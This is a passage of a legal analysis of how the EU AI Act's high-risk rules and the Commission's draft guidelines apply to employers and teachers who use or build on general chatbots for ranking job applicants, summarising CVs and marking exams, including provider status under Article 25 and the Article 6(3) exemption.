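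An employer that ranks job applicants with a general chatbot has lighter duties and a clearer position if the seller's marketing promises too much, whereas with a careful seller it may have the full duties of a provider. In a dispute, the employer will therefore want to show that the seller promoted the chatbot for hiring, and the seller will point to its terms. The employer is at a disadvantage because the evidence includes technical documentation that it is unlikely to have seen.

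In the Copilot example discussed in *CEE Legal Matters*, Microsoft's ban on using Copilot to screen CVs would not by itself prove under paragraph 12 that Copilot was outside the high-risk class. Someone would also have to compare the ban with Microsoft's product pages, documentation and sales presentations from the same period.

### Usage policies that fall in between

Paragraph 12 does not directly address every way a seller can word its policy. The likely effects below are inferred from the draft's wording, and an authority could disagree with them.

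| What the seller's materials provide | Likely effect under the draft |
|---|---|
| Customers may use the chatbot for hiring if a person reviews each decision | The chatbot is high-risk. The seller has permitted hiring, and human review does not alter the purpose |
| Customers must comply with all laws that apply to their use | The chatbot is high-risk if the seller presents it as broadly applicable, because this clause excludes no use |
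| A ban on "high-risk uses" under the AI Act, with no examples | Doubtful. The Commission wants concrete limits, and few recruiters know what the Act counts as high-risk |
| A ban on hiring in every published document, but a salesperson shows this employer how to rank CVs | The ban may well fail for this employer, because the provider's statements are part of the definition |

A policy that permits hiring with human review describes a high-risk purpose, even though the seller may think that requiring a human decision deals with the risk. Under the Act, the intended purpose includes the "specific context and conditions of use", and human review is one of those conditions.

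The result is odder when the seller excludes only some high-risk uses. Suppose it clearly forbids hiring but forgets to exclude scoring exams. Under paragraph 12, the chatbot is then intended for scoring exams, among other things, and is high-risk. When the recruiter uses it to rank her applicants, the change-of-purpose rule cannot apply, because it covers only systems that were not already high-risk. A prompt is hardly a substantial modification either. The employer would be a deployer using a high-risk system against its instructions, and would not become a provider, because the seller forgot to exclude exams.

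A court could avoid this by classifying the chatbot separately for each use, so that it was high-risk for exams and not for hiring. That would be more sensible, but Article 6 classifies systems, and the Commission does not suggest dividing them by use.

Sellers can also change their policies overnight, and the general paragraphs of the draft do not explain which version counts. If a seller clearly bans high-risk uses in March, the chatbot might no longer be high-risk, and an employer that was a deployer in February could become a provider by continuing to rank applicants with it. On another view, the system's purpose is fixed when the seller first markets it, but this view is hard to apply to an online service that the seller keeps updating. It would help an employer to keep dated copies of the terms and marketing it relied on.

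### Whether silence can amount to an intention

The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and the first rule in paragraph 12 is open to challenge. Article 3(12) refers to the use the provider intends, "as specified in the information supplied by the provider", and a seller that has not mentioned hiring has not specified it. The word "deemed" suggests that the Commission knows it is attributing to some sellers an intention they may not have had.

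Paragraph 12 also gives foreseeability a role that it does not have in the Act's classification rules. The Commission accepts in paragraph 10 that foreseeable misuse is outside the intended purpose, yet in paragraph 12 it treats a foreseeable use as intended unless the seller has excluded it. The two paragraphs are compatible, since a use only becomes misuse once the seller has excluded it. But sellers must then exclude high-risk uses to keep them out of the intended purpose, whereas the Act's definition appears to count a use as intended only if the seller has included it.

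The European Commission's earlier guidance is hard to reconcile with this approach. In an FAQ that was online in April 2026, the Commission said that general-purpose systems "may be used as high-risk AI systems in their own right" and that their providers should cooperate with the providers of the relevant high-risk systems. The Commission thus assumed that the two providers are different companies. But if a general chatbot whose seller does not exclude high-risk uses is already high-risk, the seller would often be both providers.

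There is a good argument, however, that a company selling a product for every office task has, in an ordinary sense, sold it for hiring. It would be strange if the company could escape the Act by describing its product vaguely. A maker of hiring software has to say what its product is for to attract customers, and so takes on a provider's duties. Without something like paragraph 12, the seller of a general chatbot could compete with that maker without having those duties.

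The Commission's reading seems defensible for a seller that invites customers to use its chatbot for everything, but weaker for one that lists a dozen ordinary tasks and does not mention hiring. The rule against contradictory exclusions has a stronger legal basis, because the statutory definition of intended purpose covers uses described in sales material. If a seller's website shows the chatbot shortlisting job applicants, an authority can treat hiring as an intended purpose without having to presume it.

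### What the seller owes a new provider

An employer can become the provider even when the seller's exclusion of high-risk uses is effective, for instance if the employer's written procedure tells recruiters to shortlist with the chatbot. Article 25(2), which the European Commission publishes as amended in July 2026, then normally releases the seller as provider "of that specific AI system" and requires it to help the employer comply. The help listed in the Omnibus covers technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and targeted technical access.

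The technical access would probably help the recruiter's employer most. The employer could ask for access to a fixed version of the chatbot, submit the same CVs under different names and see whether the ranking changed. The documentation might be less helpful. A seller whose chatbot was never high-risk had no duty to write the technical file that the Act requires for high-risk systems, and the amended text does not make clear whether the seller must now produce one. The seller also has to disclose only the failures it knows about, and it may never have tested the chatbot on job applications.

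Article 25(5) further limits the help by protecting trade secrets and confidential business information. The seller also may not have the information. Schnurr gives the example of Microsoft, which offers Copilot using OpenAI's GPT model. A company in that position may lack full access to information about the model in its own product, so it could not pass on details of the training data.

For most users of general chatbots, the list may make no difference. Under the last part of Article 25(2), a seller owes no help if it has clearly ruled out converting its product to high-risk use. Under paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines, a broadly marketed chatbot stays out of the high-risk class only if its seller has clearly excluded high-risk uses. The employer can become a provider by changing the chatbot's purpose only if the chatbot was outside that class. So the exclusion that exposes the employer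 to provider status will usually also free the seller from any duty to help.

A few employers would still benefit. A seller might exclude hiring from the chatbot's intended purposes but allow customers to convert it for hiring on their own responsibility. Because the seller would not have forbidden the conversion, it would owe help to a customer that carried one out. The list also helps companies that convert a tool with a narrow purpose, such as software for searching documents, because its seller may have had no reason to mention high-risk uses.

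An employer can also become the provider by putting its own name on a chatbot that is already high-risk because the seller's marketing contradicts its terms. The seller could then hardly use those terms to refuse to help. An exclusion too inconsistent to affect the chatbot's classification is not a clear specification, and nobody has changed the chatbot into a high-risk system, since it already was one.

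### "This paragraph shall not apply"

Article 25(2) exempts a seller that forbade high-risk conversion from the duty to help, using the words "This paragraph shall not apply". Read literally, those words cancel everything in paragraph 2, including the seller's release from provider status. That seller would then remain a provider, while one that forbade nothing would be released and only have to help. It seems absurd to treat the more careful seller worse.

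The rest of the sentence suggests a narrower purpose. It says that the first provider "therefore" has no obligation to cooperate or hand over documentation, and does not mention the release. A court could conclude that lawmakers meant to remove only the duty to help. But they did not limit the exception to the second subparagraph, as they could easily have done. They distinguished between paragraphs and subparagraphs elsewhere in the same provision, where the list of help refers to the obligation "laid down in the second subparagraph".

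A literal reading need not lead to the absurd result. The seller remains the provider of the chatbot it put on the market, whose purpose excludes hiring. That chatbot is not high-risk, so the seller has no high-risk duties to be released from. The employer is the provider of a legally different system, the chatbot with hiring as its purpose.

This is probably the best reading of the provision. It gives effect to every word, and it fits the facts, because the employer's sales staff may still be using the same chatbot to draft emails and the seller should remain responsible for that product. But it requires treating one piece of software as two AI systems with different purposes, an approach that has some support in the phrase "that specific AI system".

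If the seller forbids using its model for hiring and the employer ignores the ban, neither the Act's definition of intended purpose nor the word "therefore" supports treating both companies as providers of the high-risk system. A rejected applicant might prefer that reading, which would make the seller answer for its model. But it would leave the seller no way to protect itself, because the seller would have to carry out a conformity assessment for a use it had forbidden and may not know about.

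### Other routes to the seller's information

An employer that has lost its right to help under paragraph 2 might turn to Article 25(4). It requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process "used or integrated" in that system. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply fully. The amended text names AI models. It exempts those who make tools and components publicly available under a free and open-source licence, unless what they supply is a general-purpose AI model.

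Article 25(4) has no exception for suppliers that have forbidden high-risk uses. The exception at the end of Article 25(2) applies only to "this paragraph", so on a literal reading the employer could use paragraph 4 to demand what the seller may refuse to provide under paragraph 2.

That argument probably fails for the recruiter's employer. It would make the exception in paragraph 2 pointless, since a new provider could always use paragraph 4 instead. The wording of paragraph 4 also fits badly, because it concerns something used or integrated in a high-risk system, and here the chatbot is the whole system. The employer would also need the seller's agreement, and a seller that learns that a customer is using its chatbot for a forbidden purpose seems more likely to suspend the account than to negotiate about documentation.

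Paragraph 4 matters more to a company that builds its own hiring product with a supplier's consent. But Schnurr warns that if duties to share information are uncertain or excessive, suppliers could withhold their products from high-risk uses altogether. He wants the rules applied so that high-risk duties do not become general requirements for all AI suppliers. The Commission's AI Office may recommend voluntary model contract terms, which could settle some of these issues in practice.

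Finally, an employer that had become a provider could seek information under the separate rules for general-purpose models. In its answers to frequently asked questions, the European Commission notes that companies providing such models must give downstream providers of AI systems information to help them understand what the model can and cannot do. The employer could claim to be a downstream provider, but its claim would be weak if it had only bought licences, because the seller built the model into a product. The Commission also confirms that an employer does not become the provider of a model by giving its staff licences for it.

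### Objections and the status of the guidelines

The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and asked for comments by 23 June, the deadline that Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published* still gives. It later extended the deadline to 23 July, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026).

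Business groups objected that the Commission's draft guidelines leave legal uncertainties and could classify too many systems as high-risk, including general-purpose AI, according to Borak's *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* (2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) concludes from more than 130 pages of examples that the Commission intends to apply the high-risk rules broadly.

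The complaint about uncertainty is the stronger of the two. A seller cannot easily tell when its "overall presentation" begins to promote the chatbot for hiring, or whether a general reference to the Act is concrete enough. The complaint about breadth is less convincing for general chatbots, because the seller can take its product out of the high-risk class by changing what it publishes. It would have to stop advertising the chatbot for choosing candidates, which seems a reasonable condition for avoiding the duties that makers of hiring software have.

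Employers might instead complain that the easier it is for sellers to write an effective exclusion, the more often responsibility for hiring with a chatbot falls on the employer or on nobody. The Commission could reduce this problem by stating in the final version what a seller must do when it knows that many customers ignore its exclusion.

Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* says the Commission has promised to take the comments into account and adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026. Slaughter and May found no formal timetable, only a plan to agree the guidelines before the high-risk rules take effect. The Commission has already missed the February 2026 publication date given in its FAQ, and the draft came out three months after that date.

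In September 2026, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page still described the guidelines as a draft, and no final version appears to have come out by early December. The separate guidelines on Article 25 do not seem to have appeared either, even as a draft. *EU Commission splits AI Act's guidelines on high-risk systems* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the AI Office had told EU countries in September 2025 that it would cover classification and duties along the value chain in separate documents. A Commission notice reposted in the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* also lists guidelines on substantial modification.

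This order suits sellers better than employers. Sellers already know roughly how to keep a chatbot out of the high-risk class and can rewrite their terms and marketing to do so. Employers still do not know whether using such a chatbot for hiring would make them providers. Meanwhile, the draft has some practical weight. The law firm Arthur Cox considers it a useful early indication, though open to revision. Secure Privacy expects market surveillance authorities to start from the Commission's reading, so a company that departs from it will need to document its reasons.

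## Staff use an assistant to summarise CVs and mark exams

The recruiter who asked for the best ten of 200 CVs handed the whole selection to the chatbot. Many employees hand over less. In one example from Schnurr's CERRE paper, personnel staff rank candidates by hand but use a general assistant to summarise or compare CVs. In another, university teachers use the assistant to draft assignments, exam questions and model answers from existing course material, then mark students' work against those answers by hand. A teacher who pastes in a student's essay and asks for a grade hands over more than the staff in either example.

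Schnurr finds it hard to say whether the assistant's help in his two cases is "sufficiently connected" to a high-risk purpose. The Act does not use that phrase, but its Article 6(3) exemption covers AI that plays only a minor part in a high-risk decision. Lawmakers wrote the exemption for companies that make a tool for a known task, so it is easiest to ask first how it applies to such a tool, and then whether an employer using a general chatbot can rely on it.

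### The Article 6(3) exemption

Article 6(3) takes a system out of the high-risk class even though its purpose is on the Annex III list. The provider must intend the system to do at least one of the following:

- (a) perform a narrow procedural task
- (b) improve the result of work that a person has already completed
- (c) detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
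- (d) do preparatory work for an assessment that Annex III covers

The European Commission's draft guidelines give examples of each. Sorting school applications by the year group applied for is a narrow procedural task. Flagging contradictions in a finished report improves completed work. A tool that flags when an instructor suddenly marks one group of students more harshly detects a departure from a pattern. Indexing or translating application documents is preparatory work.

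A system needs to meet only one of the four conditions to be exempt, but the list is exhaustive, and the Commission wants it read narrowly because the exemption limits rules that protect fundamental rights. Data Protection Report (2026), a law firm's blog, infers that there is no general exemption for systems that pose little risk. A company that sells CV-scoring software cannot avoid the high-risk rules by showing that its scores are fair. The software would have to meet one of the four conditions, and scoring people meets none of them.

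Even a system that meets one of the conditions loses the exemption if it profiles people. The European Commission explains that profiling must involve a prediction, assessment or judgement about a person, so predicting who will work hard is profiling, but sorting people by age or height may not be.

The provider decides whether its system is exempt. It must document its reasons before it markets the system or puts it into service, and must also register the system in an EU database. Under the draft, the document should describe the system's intended purpose, explain why Annex III covers it, name the exemption condition that applies and explain why the system does not profile anyone. If the system is exempt, neither the provider nor the deployer has the high-risk duties. Market surveillance authorities can overrule the provider's assessment, and can penalise a provider that misclassified its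 system to avoid the rules.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) did not change the exemption. The three paragraphs it added to Article 6 concern product safety.

### Material influence on a decision

Article 6(3) describes exempt systems as posing no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". According to recital 53, this means having no impact on the substance, and therefore the outcome, of a decision, whether a person or a machine makes it.

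Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, treats material influence as the key issue for employers. This fairly summarises the European Commission's examples, but material influence is not a separate test. The Commission uses it to interpret the four conditions and does not let a provider rely on it alone. It also uses a similar idea to decide whether Annex III covers a hiring tool, which need not determine who gets the job as long as it "appreciably influences" the process. The draft does not explain how appreciable influence differs from material influence, and the difference may be small.

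Under the draft, general information that supports a decision can be preparatory, but a recommendation or evaluation of the particular case cannot. For example, a tool that shows a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions would qualify, unless it also suggested whether to grant the claim.

Human review does not by itself change a tool's classification, so the assistant could still be high-risk even if Schnurr's personnel staff do the ranking themselves. The Commission accepts human review only as evidence that a tool's task is procedural, preparatory or an improvement to finished work. In one of its examples, software labels job applicants as low, medium or high risk after a background check, and a person formally reviews the result. The software is still high-risk because, in practice, its labels heavily influence who advances.

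An employer or software company might also split candidate selection into small steps, with one tool extracting skills from CVs, another matching them to the vacancy and a third sorting the results. Each tool might look exempt by itself. The European Commission would assess them together if their combined output materially influences a decision about someone, and none could then rely on the exemption. A component can stay exempt only if it is genuinely separable and does not feed into that output.

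This rule is aimed at systems that somebody has set up to work together. It is less clear whether it covers a recruiter who copies text from one company's tool into another's. If she uses one chatbot for every step, there is only one system, and asking for a ranking in five prompts instead of one hardly reduces the chatbot's influence.

### Summaries and comparisons of CVs

The closest official example to Schnurr's personnel department is on the European Commission's *Employment* page, which presents the draft's examples for employers. A tool that recognises and organises information in CVs, so that recruiters can search it in a database, falls within Annex III but is exempt because it has no material impact on selection. (The page describes this as a narrow procedural task but cites point (d), which covers preparatory tasks. The final version ought to say which it means.)

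The draft guidelines treat sorting degrees into standard categories as preparatory if the tool attaches no value to them. Summarising every CV under the same headings, such as degrees, employers, dates and languages, is similar, so a tool made for such summaries should be exempt.

But to shorten a four-page CV to five lines, a chatbot has to leave things out, and if the recruiter has pasted in the job description, it will probably keep what seems relevant to the job. Choosing what is relevant is already part of assessing the candidate. The European Commission counts "competence profiles that condition shortlisting" as high-risk, and a summary written for one vacancy can easily become such a profile. Much depends on whether the recruiter still reads the CVs. If she reads only the summaries and the chatbot has left out a candidate's best experience, that candidate may do no better than one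 it ranked last.

Some comparisons are riskier still. A table of degrees and years of experience mostly repeats facts, and the Commission accepts that software which only displays unaltered employment history may fall outside Annex III. A comparison of skills usually goes beyond repeating facts. If the chatbot describes one candidate as the stronger project manager, it has profiled both by evaluating their personal data, so no exemption is available, even if the recruiter then ranks the candidates by hand.

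Schnurr's example covers both kinds of comparison, which may be why he finds it difficult to classify. The staff in it compare "skills, experience, and degrees", and comparing skills could be classified differently from comparing degrees.

### Exam questions, model answers and grades

Surveys show that many teachers use AI, but they are less informative about marking. In a poll of more than 2,000 American public school teachers by Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation, six in ten had used AI tools for their work in the past school year (Fortune, 2025). According to Idaho Education News, 37% used them at least once a month to prepare lessons, and grading was among the less common uses.

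A larger survey by TPT, an online marketplace for schools, reached 11,500 people around the world. Of these, 81% were classroom teachers and the rest were administrators or support staff. THE Journal's *80% of Teachers Are Using AI Tools in the Classroom* (2026) reports that 58% used generative AI regularly or occasionally and another 22% had tried it once or twice. The most common use was creating teaching materials. If TPT recruited respondents from its own customers, they may be unusually keen on such tools.

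Both surveys count teachers who only make worksheets with AI as users, so the headline figures greatly overstate how many use it for marking. Some teachers do, however. The news agency UNB reports that Darren Barkett, an English teacher at a Colorado high school, uses ChatGPT to grade multiple-choice tests and essays. European law does not apply to his classroom, but a teacher in the EU could do the same.

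Under point 3(b) of Annex III, systems intended for evaluating learning outcomes are high-risk. The European Commission limits this to summative assessment, which leads to or counts towards a grade or qualification. It excludes formative assessment, which only gives students feedback to help them improve. In one example, a learning assistant gives students progress reports, which would normally be formative, but the system is high-risk because teachers also consult the reports when they decide on grades.

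Schnurr's university teachers first use a chatbot to write exam questions. The Commission exempts a tool that checks a teacher's exam for errors and unclear wording, since it improves finished work without changing the content or difficulty. That reasoning does not cover a chatbot that writes the questions, because there is no finished exam to improve. Drafting questions still looks preparatory, because it happens before anyone is assessed and the chatbot needs only course material, not information about students.

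The model answers are harder to classify. They too come before the marking and involve no judgement of any student, which suggests that they are preparatory, but they set the standard for the marks. If the chatbot leaves out a valid solution, every student who used that solution may lose points, and a teacher with 150 scripts might not notice.

The Commission treats a tool that writes a job description from qualifications chosen by a recruiter as exempt. If the tool itself works out what qualifications the job requires, it is high-risk, at least as Data Protection Report reads a rather ambiguous example. Job criteria determine who can get the job, much as a marking standard determines who passes. By that logic, the university is fairly safe if its teachers write the marking scheme and the chatbot only turns it into full solutions, but less safe if the chatbot decides what a good answer must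 contain.

The case of the teacher who asks for a grade is much simpler if the essay counts towards a final result. The European Commission regards tools that propose grades for such work as high-risk, even if the teacher can change the grade. Removing the student's name would not help, because even if it prevented profiling, proposing a grade would still not meet any of the four conditions.

A more careful teacher might mark the essay first and ask the chatbot for a second opinion. The Commission does not count this as improving completed work if it produces a materially different result or alters someone's legal position, and a chatbot that suggests a pass where the teacher gave a fail does both. The teacher could instead ask whether the mark is out of line with their earlier marking. That would be closer to condition (c), provided the chatbot only explained the discrepancy and did not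 suggest a new mark.

The classification of multiple-choice tests like Barkett's is less certain. Comparing ticked boxes with a teacher's answer key is almost arithmetic, and the Commission exempts a tool that calculates a student's average from existing marks. However, its example of high-risk grading expressly includes tests and quizzes, with no exception for those that can be marked without judgement.

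### From formatting to scoring

The table lists these tasks roughly in order of how much the tool contributes to a decision about someone. Each classification is for a tool made only for that task. The entries marked probable or doubtful are inferences from the draft's examples.

| Task | Likely classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Giving feedback on practice work | Outside Annex III | The feedback does not count towards a grade |
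| Converting CVs to one format | Exempt | It changes the presentation and assesses nobody |
| Averaging marks that a teacher has given | Exempt | It is a simple calculation |
| Checking a teacher's exam for errors | Exempt | It improves finished work without changing the substance |
| Summarising every CV under fixed headings | Probably exempt | It repeats facts, though omissions can matter |
| Drafting exam questions | Probably exempt | It precedes the assessment and uses no student data |
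| Summarising CVs for a particular vacancy | Doubtful | The tool selects the facts that seem relevant to the job |
| Writing model answers | Doubtful | The tool may set the standard for every student's mark |
| Giving a second opinion on a mark | Probably high-risk | It can change the result |
| Comparing candidates' strengths | High-risk | It assesses individuals, which is profiling |
| Proposing a grade that counts | High-risk | It evaluates learning outcomes |
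| Scoring or ranking candidates | High-risk | It evaluates and filters applicants |

Whether a tool is exempt or falls outside Annex III matters mainly to its provider, which has to document and register the tool if it is exempt.

### Who can claim the exemption for a chatbot

A general chatbot can do every task in the table, but its seller has probably not assessed it for any of them. Whether an employer can benefit from the exemption depends first on what the seller has published.

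A seller that advertises the chatbot for everything and excludes no uses can hardly claim to intend it only for preparatory work. The whole chatbot is then high-risk under the draft, and an employer whose staff merely reformat CVs is the deployer of a high-risk system. If a public university counts as a public authority, the ban on using unregistered high-risk systems would have the absurd result of stopping its teachers from using the chatbot even to draft exam questions.

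An employer is better off if the seller has effectively excluded high-risk uses. The employer then becomes a provider only if it changes the chatbot's purpose in a way that makes the chatbot high-risk "under Article 6", which includes the exemption. An employer that adopts the chatbot only to put CVs into a standard format has therefore not made it high-risk, even on the broad reading, under which using it for a high-risk task is enough to change its purpose. Neither Schnurr nor the Commission makes this argument, but it follows from the wording and would protect much ordinary office work.

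It also leaves a gap, because providers must document and register exempt systems, and this employer has avoided becoming a provider. A company that sells a CV organiser has to record why it is exempt and enter it in the database, while an employer that gets the same result from a chatbot apparently has to do neither. The European Commission encourages deployers to check the database when they buy an exempt system, but they would find no entry for the chatbot. An authority might answer that anyone who gives a system an Annex III purpose should count as its provider, at least for documentation. That would be a modest requirement, but the text does not clearly support it.

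Employers would be wise to write the assessment anyway. The four items the Commission expects from providers would fit on a page, and writing them would require the employer to decide which tasks it allows. An instruction that staff may use the chatbot "for CVs" would weaken the employer's position, because it covers ranking as well as formatting. An instruction that permits summaries under fixed headings and forbids comparing candidates would support the claim that the chatbot's role is preparatory, as long as staff follow it.

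### Where to set the threshold

The scale matters most to those who accept the broad reading, as Data Protection Report does. It lists using general-purpose tools for a high-risk purpose as one way of becoming a provider, and advises employers to prevent this with policies and, ideally, technical controls. If that is right, and if summarising a CV for a vacancy is high-risk, a personnel department could make its employer a provider with an ordinary prompt.

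Schnurr warns in the CERRE paper that a low threshold could turn many deployers into providers, because general-purpose systems are designed for many uses in many fields. His warning covers universities as well as personnel departments. The paper's series had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, and Microsoft would suffer if employers became afraid to use its assistant. The argument is still sound. A university should not need a quality management system and a conformity assessment because a lecturer asked for a draft exam question.

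A high threshold has the opposite problem. Suppose personnel staff start by having a chatbot summarise CVs under fixed headings. A few months later they add the job description to get more useful summaries. By the end of the year they are asking which candidates look strongest and reading those CVs first. Each step is small, and nobody ever decides that the company will select its employees with a chatbot. If the Act's high-risk protections applied only after such a decision, applicants would have none of them, even though the chatbot would be doing much of the selection.

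Schnurr recommends that the Commission's guidance address systems that gradually come to support high-risk purposes "through the everyday actions of a deployer's staff". He also thinks that whether a general-purpose system becomes high-risk when used in a high-risk area should depend on how significantly it contributes to the process.

That is a better measure than the employee's job title or the subject of the prompt, and it would not treat most summaries and draft questions as high-risk. But it does not fully solve the problem of use that grows gradually. By the end of the year the chatbot's contribution is clearly significant, but the employer's documents may still describe it as a writing aid. The Commission would have to explain when regular use by staff becomes the employer's purpose.

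Schnurr also suggests that the AI Office consider checking periodically whether the many small updates to a high-risk system together amount to a substantial modification, though he notes that this would add to compliance costs. Employers could review their staff's use of a chatbot in the same way, perhaps by asking a few recruiters and teachers each term to show what they use it for. An employer that found requests for rankings or grades would have to stop them or accept them as its own practice.

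## A company builds a hiring tool or agent on a general model

An employer that adopts chatbot ranking of candidates as company practice will probably want better results than its recruiters get by improvising. It can save a good prompt for everyone to use, or give the chatbot job profiles and interview criteria. It can put the resulting assistant on its intranet under its own name. With a little programming it can send CVs straight to a model, and with more money it can train that model further on its past hiring decisions. At some point along this scale, the employer is making its own product rather than using another company's.

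Two provisions can make the company a provider. Article 3(3) applies if it develops a system and puts it into service under its own name, even if only for its own staff. The change-of-purpose rule in Article 25(1)(c) can apply even if the company didn't develop the system or put its name on it.

The table shows how these provisions probably apply if the company has officially adopted the tool for ranking applicants and the seller has effectively excluded hiring from its own product's purpose.

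| What the company sets up | Does it develop a system? | Is it the provider of a high-risk system? | Is it the provider of a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A saved prompt in a shared library | Hardly | Probably, through a change of purpose | No |
| A configured assistant with company documents | Doubtful | Very probably, through a change of purpose | No |
| The same assistant under the company's name | Arguably | Very probably, by either route | No |
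| A tool that calls a model through an API | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same tool with a fine-tuned model | Yes | Yes | Almost never |

### A saved prompt and a configured assistant

Suppose a recruiter finds a prompt that ranks CVs well, and the head of recruitment adds it to a library for the whole department. The Act does not define "develops", but it defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as recommendations. A prompt by itself infers nothing, so the company has hardly developed a system, and the definition of a provider in Article 3(3) does not apply.

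The change-of-purpose rule is more likely to make the company a provider. A recruiter who saves the prompt for her own use is in much the same position as one who retypes it each time. But when the head of recruitment publishes it for colleagues, the company has told its staff in writing what to use the chatbot for, which is close to a written procedure.

Many workplace chatbots also let customers set up a configured assistant, a version of the chatbot with standing instructions and a set of documents to consult. A personnel department could upload its job profiles and instruct the assistant to shortlist applicants. The model is the same, but the company has written instructions that state a purpose, and staff can use the assistant for that purpose without setting it up themselves. This is probably the most a company can do to give a chatbot a new purpose without writing code.

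An assistant's instructions matter more than its documents in determining whether it is high-risk. An assistant that answers questions about parental leave from the staff handbook contains plenty of company data, but it performs none of the tasks listed in Annex III.

### The company's own name

Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #22* (2025), a law firm's briefing for employers, discusses this harmless kind of assistant, in which an employer gives a general-purpose system such as ChatGPT or Gemini specific instructions and its internal policies so that employees can ask about the policies. Freshfields thinks the employer could be a provider if it puts the assistant into service under its own name or trademark. The employer would probably remain a deployer if it does not rebrand the system and only adds its own data, without altering the pre-training data or the architecture.

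The two assistants may be technically identical, so the outcome depends on the name. But Article 3(3) requires development as well as a name, and Freshfields does not explain how the employer meets the development condition. The rebranding rule in Article 25(1)(a) does not make the employer a provider here, because it applies only to high-risk systems, and an assistant that explains the travel policy is not one. Freshfields seems to assume that adding instructions and documents can count as developing a system. That stretches the meaning of "develop", though a court might accept it because staff see what looks like their company's own product.

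The answer matters little in this example because the provider of a system that is not high-risk has few duties. The main one is to make sure people know they are dealing with AI.

An assistant that ranks applicants brings much heavier duties, and whose name is on it matters less. An employer that leaves its logo off can still become the provider, because Article 25(1)(c) does not mention names, pre-training data or architecture. Freshfields lists recruitment with a chatbot designed for other purposes as a further scenario, but does not work out the result. Employers cannot safely apply its reassurance about added data to a hiring assistant.

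### A CV-ranking tool that calls a model

The clearest case is a recruiting tool described in Schnurr's CERRE paper on evolving AI systems. The tool sends CVs and a prepared prompt to a general-purpose system through an API, which lets one program send requests to another, and returns a ranked shortlist.

Schnurr concludes that a company that builds a hiring tool or agent on a general model becomes a provider under Article 25(1)(c), even though it has not technically changed the model or the general-purpose system.

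This result seems right on any reading of the rule, because the company designed the tool to rank applicants and presumably states that purpose in its specification and user guide. Schnurr's reasoning also affects simpler arrangements. The core of the tool is a prompt template, and the rest may be a few dozen lines of code. If the technical work is irrelevant, a company that officially adopts the same template in its prompt library should be in the same position.

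Article 3(3) may lead to the same result more directly. Under Recital 97, a model becomes an AI system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. A company whose program calls a bare model has added such components, and so has developed its own system. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that integrates a model into a system and puts that system into service may likewise be the system's provider. A company that pays a software consultancy to build the tool can also be the provider, because the definition includes those who have others develop a system.

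The difference between the routes could matter to a company that builds its tool directly on a model. Article 25(1)(c) covers only changes to the purpose of an existing AI system, and a model is not a system. If the company also gives its tool no name, it might argue that neither provision applies. A court would probably reject this argument, because a company that builds a tool and has its recruiters use it is acting in its own name in any ordinary sense, even without a logo on the screen. Still, the Act does not explain what a name means for a product that nobody outside the company sees.

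Building a tool can also create paperwork, even when the tool does very little. A company that develops its own CV formatter and puts it into service under its own name is the provider of a system in the field of recruitment. Even if the Article 6(3) exemption applies, the company has to document and register the tool, but an employer that formats CVs with a chatbot apparently doesn't have to do either.

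The law firm Arthur Cox notes that under the Commission's draft classification guidelines, a system can be high-risk even if nobody uses it. A tool for ranking candidates is therefore high-risk as soon as the company makes it available to recruiters for that purpose, even if they ignore it. With an ordinary chatbot, by contrast, how staff use it may be the only sign that its purpose has changed.

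The company that builds the tool is better placed to carry out a provider's duties than an employer whose recruiter uses a general chatbot. It can use a fixed prompt, log every ranking and test the tool on old applications before anyone relies on it. But it still cannot examine the data another company used to train the model.

### Changes after the first version

A company that has become the provider of its tool keeps that role when it changes the tool, but a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. Schnurr gives the example of a retailer that buys a system the vendor has assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's personnel department then uses it to evaluate existing employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance data, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' video recordings. These changes probably amount to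 a substantial modification if the original assessment did not anticipate them.

The retailer would then replace the vendor as provider under Article 25(1)(b). If it had built the system itself, it would already be the provider and would have to assess the system again.

Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might extend the system to all its vacancies, retrain it regularly on the latest twelve months of applications, or adjust the scoring weights in a settings menu that the vendor supplies. Schnurr does not settle these cases. New weights could disadvantage some applicants even if the code and training data stay the same, so a test limited to technical changes would miss such an adjustment.

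A change that the provider planned for in the first assessment does not count as a substantial modification. A company that builds its own tool therefore has a reason to assess it for more kinds of job than it needs at first. This costs more at the start but may avoid a second assessment. Even when a second one is necessary, the Commission's general guide to EU product rules does not require the company to repeat tests on aspects that the change does not affect.

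### A fine-tuned model and the one-third threshold

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. A company might use its own past applications and hiring decisions, hoping the model will learn what its recruiters look for, though it may also learn their prejudices. The company is the provider of the hiring system whether it fine-tunes or not. By fine-tuning, it may also become the provider of a general-purpose AI model, with duties from a different chapter of the Act. The Commission enforces those duties, whereas national authorities supervise most high-risk systems.

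According to the European Commission, a company that modifies another company's model becomes a model provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models). The Commission's indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

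For a language model, a common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) times the number of tokens (small pieces of text) that it processes. Suppose the original model has 70 billion parameters and its maker trained it on 15 trillion tokens:

- **Original training:** 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations
- **Threshold:** one third of that, or 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations
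- **Fine-tuning:** 40,000 applications of 1,500 tokens each, processed three times, make 180 million tokens, so 6 × 70 billion × 180 million ≈ 7.6 × 10¹⁹ operations

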